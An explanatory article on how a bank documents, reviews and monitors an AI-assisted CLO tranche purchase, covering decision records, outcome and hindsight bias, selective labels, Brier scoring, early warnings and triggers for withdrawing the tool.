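The OCC's framework also covers records detailed enough to reconstruct significant AI actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. A one-page record is enough for the tranche if the bank attaches the full assessment. In the version below, the bank has weighted the two estimates equally and kept to its €4m loss budget. The lawyer has not yet given an opinion on the disputed clause.

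| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Buy €10m of the tranche and hold it for five years. |
| Stakes | Gain €0.75m if it performs, lose €4m if it is impaired. |
| Estimates before comparison | Analyst 20%, written down before seeing the AI's assessment. AI system 8%. |
| Estimates after comparison | Both unchanged. The two agree on how the payments work but put the chance of a bad period at 21.5% (analyst) and 8.6% (AI). |
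| Estimate used | 14%, the simple average, because neither has a track record on such tranches. |
| Checks done | A colleague added up the loan tape and found no duplicates, read the 110% test in the contract and recalculated the 80-default figure. A separately written payment model also gave 800 failures in 10,000 runs. The colleague traced 20 of the 60 citations and found no errors. |
| Doubts left | The chance of a bad period, which nobody can check. The disputed clause: the unfavourable reading would raise the 14% to about 19%. |
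| Rule used | Expected value, buying below 15.8%. The committee chose the rule and the equal weights before it saw either estimate. |
| Expected value | +€85,000 |
| Limit set | €4m of possible losses on all purchases that rely on this AI system. This purchase uses the whole amount. |
| Alternatives | €20m would break the limit. Declining would give up €85,000 on average. No specialist could finish a review in time. |
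| Dissent | The analyst would decline. |
| AI system | Vendor, version, underlying model and date. Files, instructions and full output attached. |
| Named owner | The head of credit investment, by name, who had the authority to decline. |
| What would reverse it before closing | The unfavourable reading of the clause, or any other fact that raises the average above 15.8%. |
| What would reverse it afterwards | A bid above 100.9% of face value, or above 98.4% if the unfavourable reading turns out to be right. |

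The bank should attach numbers to its doubts, as the entries on the clause show. On the unfavourable reading, the AI's estimate is 11% and the analyst's is 27.5%, which average about 19%. A €10m purchase would then lose about €0.16m on average. Since that reading has a 40% chance of being right, finding out which reading is correct before closing is worth up to about €66,000. If the record contained only "14%, one clause unresolved", the committee would have no reason to call the lawyer again.

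The last two rows differ because the purchase is hard to undo. The bank can avoid a bad deal at no cost before closing, but afterward it can get out only by finding a buyer at a good enough price. Writing down that price in advance makes it harder for the owner to hold on in the hope of avoiding an embarrassing loss.

The system that stores the record should timestamp each estimate, so that nobody can read the AI's 8%, write down 20%, and claim the 20% came first. The owner should sign before the purchase closes. Anyone who learns something later should add a dated note and leave the original text unchanged.

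If regulators ask whether a manager took reasonable steps, a written record of doubts about the assessment may be the best evidence that they did. Without it, the manager has to rely on the memories of colleagues who also have reputations to protect. Some bankers will object that written doubts could help anyone who sues the bank. That risk is real, and a bank shouldn't write down a doubt and then ignore it.

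The greater danger is that fear of lawsuits makes the entries vague. "Model limitations apply" would fit any deal, so the committee learns nothing from it about this one. Whoever records a doubt should name the clause, assumption or missing document behind it and, where possible, state how far it could move the estimate.

People may also ask the AI to complete the form. It can fill in the version number and list the citations, but the owner should write the reasons for buying and the conditions for reversing the decision. A reviewer can test this by asking the owner to explain, without looking at the form, what would have made them decline. For this tranche, the answer should include the clause.

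## Judging afterwards whether the decision was sound

Suppose the tranche fails in its third year and the bank loses €4m. The analyst had put the risk at 20% and the AI at 8%. Both estimates meant that the tranche would probably perform but could fail. People will still say that the analyst was right and the committee should have listened, because the analyst's estimate was higher.

An impairment is 2.5 times as likely if the true risk was the analyst's 20% as if it was 8%, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the analyst's figure by 2.5. A committee that began with no preference between the two figures should, after an impairment, give the analyst's a 71% chance of being nearer the truth. If the tranche performs, the odds are multiplied by 80 ÷ 92, or 0.87, and the chance falls only from 50% to 47%. It takes about seven performing tranches to offset the evidence from one impairment.

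The bank can learn from the failure without calling the purchase a mistake. If the same assessor is likely to be right about the next tranche, the combined estimate of the failure risk for an identical deal rises from 14% to 16.6%, and the bank should decline it. The first purchase was still reasonable at 14%. A bank that makes ten such purchases has a 78% chance of at least one failure if the failures are independent. A reckless purchase can also turn out well. Buying €20m of a tranche with a 40% risk of failure loses €2.3m on average, but the tranche performs 60% of the time.

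The cause of a failure is often better evidence of whether the decision was sound than the failure itself. If the loan tape listed 15 loans twice and nobody had added up the loans, the decision was bad, and would have been bad even if the tranche had performed. If a recession ruined most mezzanine tranches of that year, the bank lost on a risk it had written down and accepted.

### What people do when they know the outcome

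Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the odds were the same. Seven of the eight students the researchers asked said the outcome shouldn't count, yet those seven still showed the bias.

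In another of their experiments, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to +30, students rated the gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated the safe choice lower when they learned that the gamble would have won (9.3, against 15.1 when it would have lost). So people can also criticize a committee unfairly for declining a tranche if they learn that the tranche did well.

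The original samples were small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. The bias also appeared among the 44 people who said outcomes shouldn't count. Most participants, however, thought outcomes should count, so a review committee told to ignore the result may openly disagree.

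Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is fair evidence of whether a decision was sound when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A dated decision record supplies most of that information, so a reviewer who has one has little reason to rely on the outcome.

Rewarding people for outcomes can also distort later decisions. A model by the economist Loewenfeld predicts that outcome bias can lead an employer to reward the worse choice if it usually pays more. For example, buying a tranche with a 20% risk of loss can lose money on average, yet look like a good decision four times out of five.

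Hindsight bias is a separate problem because it changes what people think the odds were. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes an experiment in which people read short accounts of real events, such as a British war in Nepal in 1814. Some were also told which of four outcomes had happened, though most of these reports were false. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome from the account. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an outcome a higher probability if they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. An increase that large would raise the bank's 14% to about 25% and make a reasonable purchase look reckless.

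The evidence for hindsight bias is mixed. FORRT's replication database entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. Still, in an experiment with 85 investment bankers, reported in *Hindsight Bias, Risk Perception, and Investment Performance*, those with more hindsight bias performed worse.

A bank can guard against both biases by having someone judge each decision from its record before learning the outcome. The review should include deals that performed, since a bank that reviews only its losses will miss the bad decisions that happened to turn out well.

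### The deals nobody followed

The bank will learn how its purchases turned out but may never learn what happened to the tranches it declined. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes the same gap in bail decisions, where the judge must release a defendant for the court to find out whether they would return for trial.

This gap can make an overcautious rule look faultless. Suppose a bank is offered 100 tranches on the example's terms, half with an 8% risk of failure and half with a 20% risk. It would gain €37m on average by buying all 50 of the safer ones. If it buys only ten of them, its average gain falls to €7.4m, but there is a 43% chance that none of the ten fails, and its accounts don't show the €29.6m in expected gains it gave up.

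Missing outcomes also make it hard to estimate the risk of the whole market. If the bank bought 60 of 100 tranches and five failed, the failure rate for all 100 could be from 5% to 45%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers cases where the decision-maker may have had information that the records lack. Without strong assumptions, its method gives only a range for how well an algorithm would do. A single answer requires, among other assumptions, that every kind of case had some chance of acceptance, which is not true if the bank always declines above 15.8%.

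The cheapest way to check a refusal is to keep tracking the declined deal. This is often possible because another investor usually buys a declined tranche, whereas a rejected borrower may never get a loan. The bank can save its original estimates and compare them each year with the tranche's rating, test results and payments. It can't do this for private deals with no public reports. The comparison can also mislead if the seller improved the terms after the refusal, because the bank is then tracking a tranche with different terms from the one it declined.

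In **reject inference**, consumer lenders estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved and add those estimates to the data. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could test this unusually well because a lender in Spain had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of those borrowers, 66% fell seriously behind on payments, compared with 39% of those the lender had accepted in the normal way.

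The gains from reject inference were modest. A model trained only on accepted loans would have approved a group in which 23.9% went bad. The best method reduced this to 22.1%, but assuming that every rejected applicant would default raised it to 31.4%.

Kozodoi and colleagues found that rejected applicants were more useful for evaluating a model than for training it. They gave each rejected applicant a random outcome based on an existing model's estimate of the risk, then scored the new model on accepted and rejected applicants together, and repeated this many times. The typical error in the estimated AUC fell from 0.12 to 0.01. They calculated that better evaluation was worth up to 5.7 cents per dollar lent, compared with 2.1 cents for better training.

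This approach is circular for the bank, because whichever estimate it uses to fill in the missing outcomes, the AI's 8% or the analyst's 20%, will look accurate. There are also too few CLO defaults to train on. In simulations, the training method helped most when 2% to 5% of accepted loans were bad, but only 0.14% of the CLO tranches in S&P's count since 2010 had defaulted.

In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree. If every analyst would decline a certain kind of deal, the bank could record such deals as failures. But if the analysts all share a mistaken dislike of software loans, the bank would record some good deals as failures.

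A bank could also buy small amounts of tranches it would normally refuse. Wei (2021) points out in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* that a model updated only on accepted cases may make worse decisions than one that sometimes accepts a case in order to learn from it. Buying €1m of a tranche with a 20% risk costs €20,000 on average and can lose €400,000. The bank should choose these tranches at random from those it declined, since otherwise it will pick the ones it came closest to accepting. The purchases should count towards the loss budget. They are worth making only if holders see information that outsiders don't, because the bank can follow a public deal without buying it at almost no cost.

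The bank can also compare reviewers who differ in strictness, using a method that *The Selective Labels Problem* calls contraction. Suppose a lenient analyst approves 80 of 100 tranches and a strict one approves 50 of another 100. The bank takes the lenient analyst's 80, whose outcomes it knows, and removes the 30 that the AI rated riskiest. If three of the remaining 50 failed, compared with six of the strict analyst's 50, the AI probably chose better at the same level of strictness.

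The comparison works only if the two analysts received similar deals. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that research on bail relied on nearly random assignment of cases to judges. A bank that gives its hardest deals to its most senior analyst can't make the comparison. The comparison also provides no information about deals that even the lenient analyst refused.

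### Scoring a series of estimates

Once the bank has a set of known outcomes, it can compare its forecasters using the Brier score, where lower is better. An impairment counts as 1 and a clean outcome as 0. In this invented series, the brackets after each forecast show the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

| Tranche | AI | Analyst | Simple average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% (0.006) | 20% (0.040) | 14% (0.020) | Performed |
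| 2 | 4% (0.002) | 10% (0.010) | 7% (0.005) | Performed |
| 3 | 25% (0.563) | 20% (0.640) | 22.5% (0.601) | Impaired |
| 4 | 12% (0.014) | 30% (0.090) | 21% (0.044) | Performed |
| 5 | 6% (0.004) | 20% (0.040) | 13% (0.017) | Performed |
| **Brier score** | **0.118** | **0.164** | **0.137** | |

The AI comes first, but five tranches are weak evidence. If the first tranche had also failed, the scores would be 0.286 for the AI, 0.284 for the analyst and 0.281 for the average, putting the AI last. A reliable comparison needs dozens of resolved cases, as does a calibration test. The average can never score worse than the midpoint of the other two scores.

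A bank that used the average would have bought tranches 1, 2 and 5. If it scored predictions only on those tranches, it would leave out the one failure, and a tool that always answered 0% would get a perfect score. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example in which every accepted case succeeds, so the error on accepted cases is lowest for the most extreme model that the designers allow.

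The bank also shouldn't compare scores from different years. A forecaster who correctly says 8% every time scores about 0.074, and one who correctly says 20% every time scores 0.160, so even a perfect tool will seem to get worse in a recession. The bank should instead compare the tool's score with the scores of other forecasts for the same tranches.

The score doesn't measure money either, because it ignores the break-even point. At €20m per purchase, the bank would have bought four tranches and gained €6m if it had followed the AI's estimates. It would have gained €4.5m using the average and €1.5m using the analyst's estimates. The bank should record both the score and the money gained or lost.

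### Signals that arrive before impairment

The bank will not want to wait five years to find out that a tool is bad, so it will look for early warnings in downgrades and failed coverage tests. Suppose, as in the example of buying in stages, that half of the tranches that will be impaired have a warning in the first year, as do 10% of the others. For a tranche with a 14% risk of impairment, a warning in that year raises the risk to 45%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 8%.

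A warning is much weaker evidence than an impairment about who made the better forecast. A warning has a probability of 13.2% if the AI's 8% forecast is right and 18% if the analyst's 20% forecast is right. It multiplies the odds in the analyst's favour by only 1.36, while an impairment multiplies them by 2.5, so about three independent warnings provide as much evidence as one impairment.

Warnings are rarely independent, though. A rating agency that changes its method may downgrade 30 tranches in a day, which is closer to one piece of evidence than to 30. Most of the coverage-test breaches that Wang counted among US CLOs in 2026 happened during a single selloff. If the rating agency uses the same AI model as the bank, a lack of downgrades may only mean that both missed the same problem.

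Coverage tests can mislead in both directions. A failed test below the mezzanine tranche benefits the mezzanine holder, and a pool can pass its tests even as it weakens. For example, if the contract counts loans at face value, the manager can sell €10m of sound loans at 95% of face value and use the proceeds to buy riskier ones at 85%. The pool's face value rises by about €1.2m, so the test ratio improves even though the loans are worse.

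### When to restrict or withdraw the tool

A bank that stops using an AI system after any failure will discard good systems. If a system correctly gives each of ten independent tranches an 8% chance of failing, there is a 57% chance that at least one will fail. Before the results come in, when nobody has a loss to explain, the bank should instead decide which results would make it stop using the system. It should also calculate how often an accurate system would produce those results by chance.

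| Trigger | Chance of a false alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more errors in 50 checked lines, if earlier tests found a 2% error rate | 1.8% | Stop using the tool until someone finds the cause |
| Ten or more first-year warnings among 40 tranches rated 8% | 3.2% | Halve the tool's loss budget and investigate |
| Five or more impairments among 20 tranches rated 8% | 1.8% | Stop using its risk estimates, but keep it for reading contracts |
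| Three or fewer impairments among 50 declined tranches rated 20% | 0.6% | Check whether the estimates are too high |

The last trigger is meant to catch excessive caution, and it works only if the bank has tracked the deals it declined. The same tests should apply to the analyst's estimates, with the numbers adjusted.

The document check is the most useful of the four because it produces a result within days. The warning count is weak because it would trigger only about 11% of the time if the true risk were 16% instead of 8%, so the bank should not be reassured when it doesn't trigger. The false-alarm rates for warnings and impairments assume independent outcomes, but one recession could set off both triggers even if the tool is good. The bank should still cut its purchases while it investigates, then check whether the tool did worse than the analyst on the same tranches.

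The bank should restrict its use of the AI when the underlying model changes, even if nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the old version put the chance of failure near 8% for each of 50 tranches, and four have failed. The observed failure rate is 8%, with a plausible range of 2% to 19%. If the bank counts each old case as half a case for the new version, it has the equivalent of two failures in 25, and the range widens to between 1% and 26%. The weight of one-half is a judgment. A larger weight is reasonable if the new version gives nearly the same estimates on past deals. Better accuracy on those deals is only weak evidence that the new version is better, because it may have been trained on their outcomes.

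Vendors don't always announce changes, so the bank should also run the same few test deals through the system every month. If an estimate falls outside its usual range, the bank should treat the system as a new model until the vendor explains why.

After a bank withdraws a tool, it still holds the tranches it bought using the tool's estimates. Someone has to reassess each one without those estimates, starting with the ones the bank would have declined on the analyst's figure alone.
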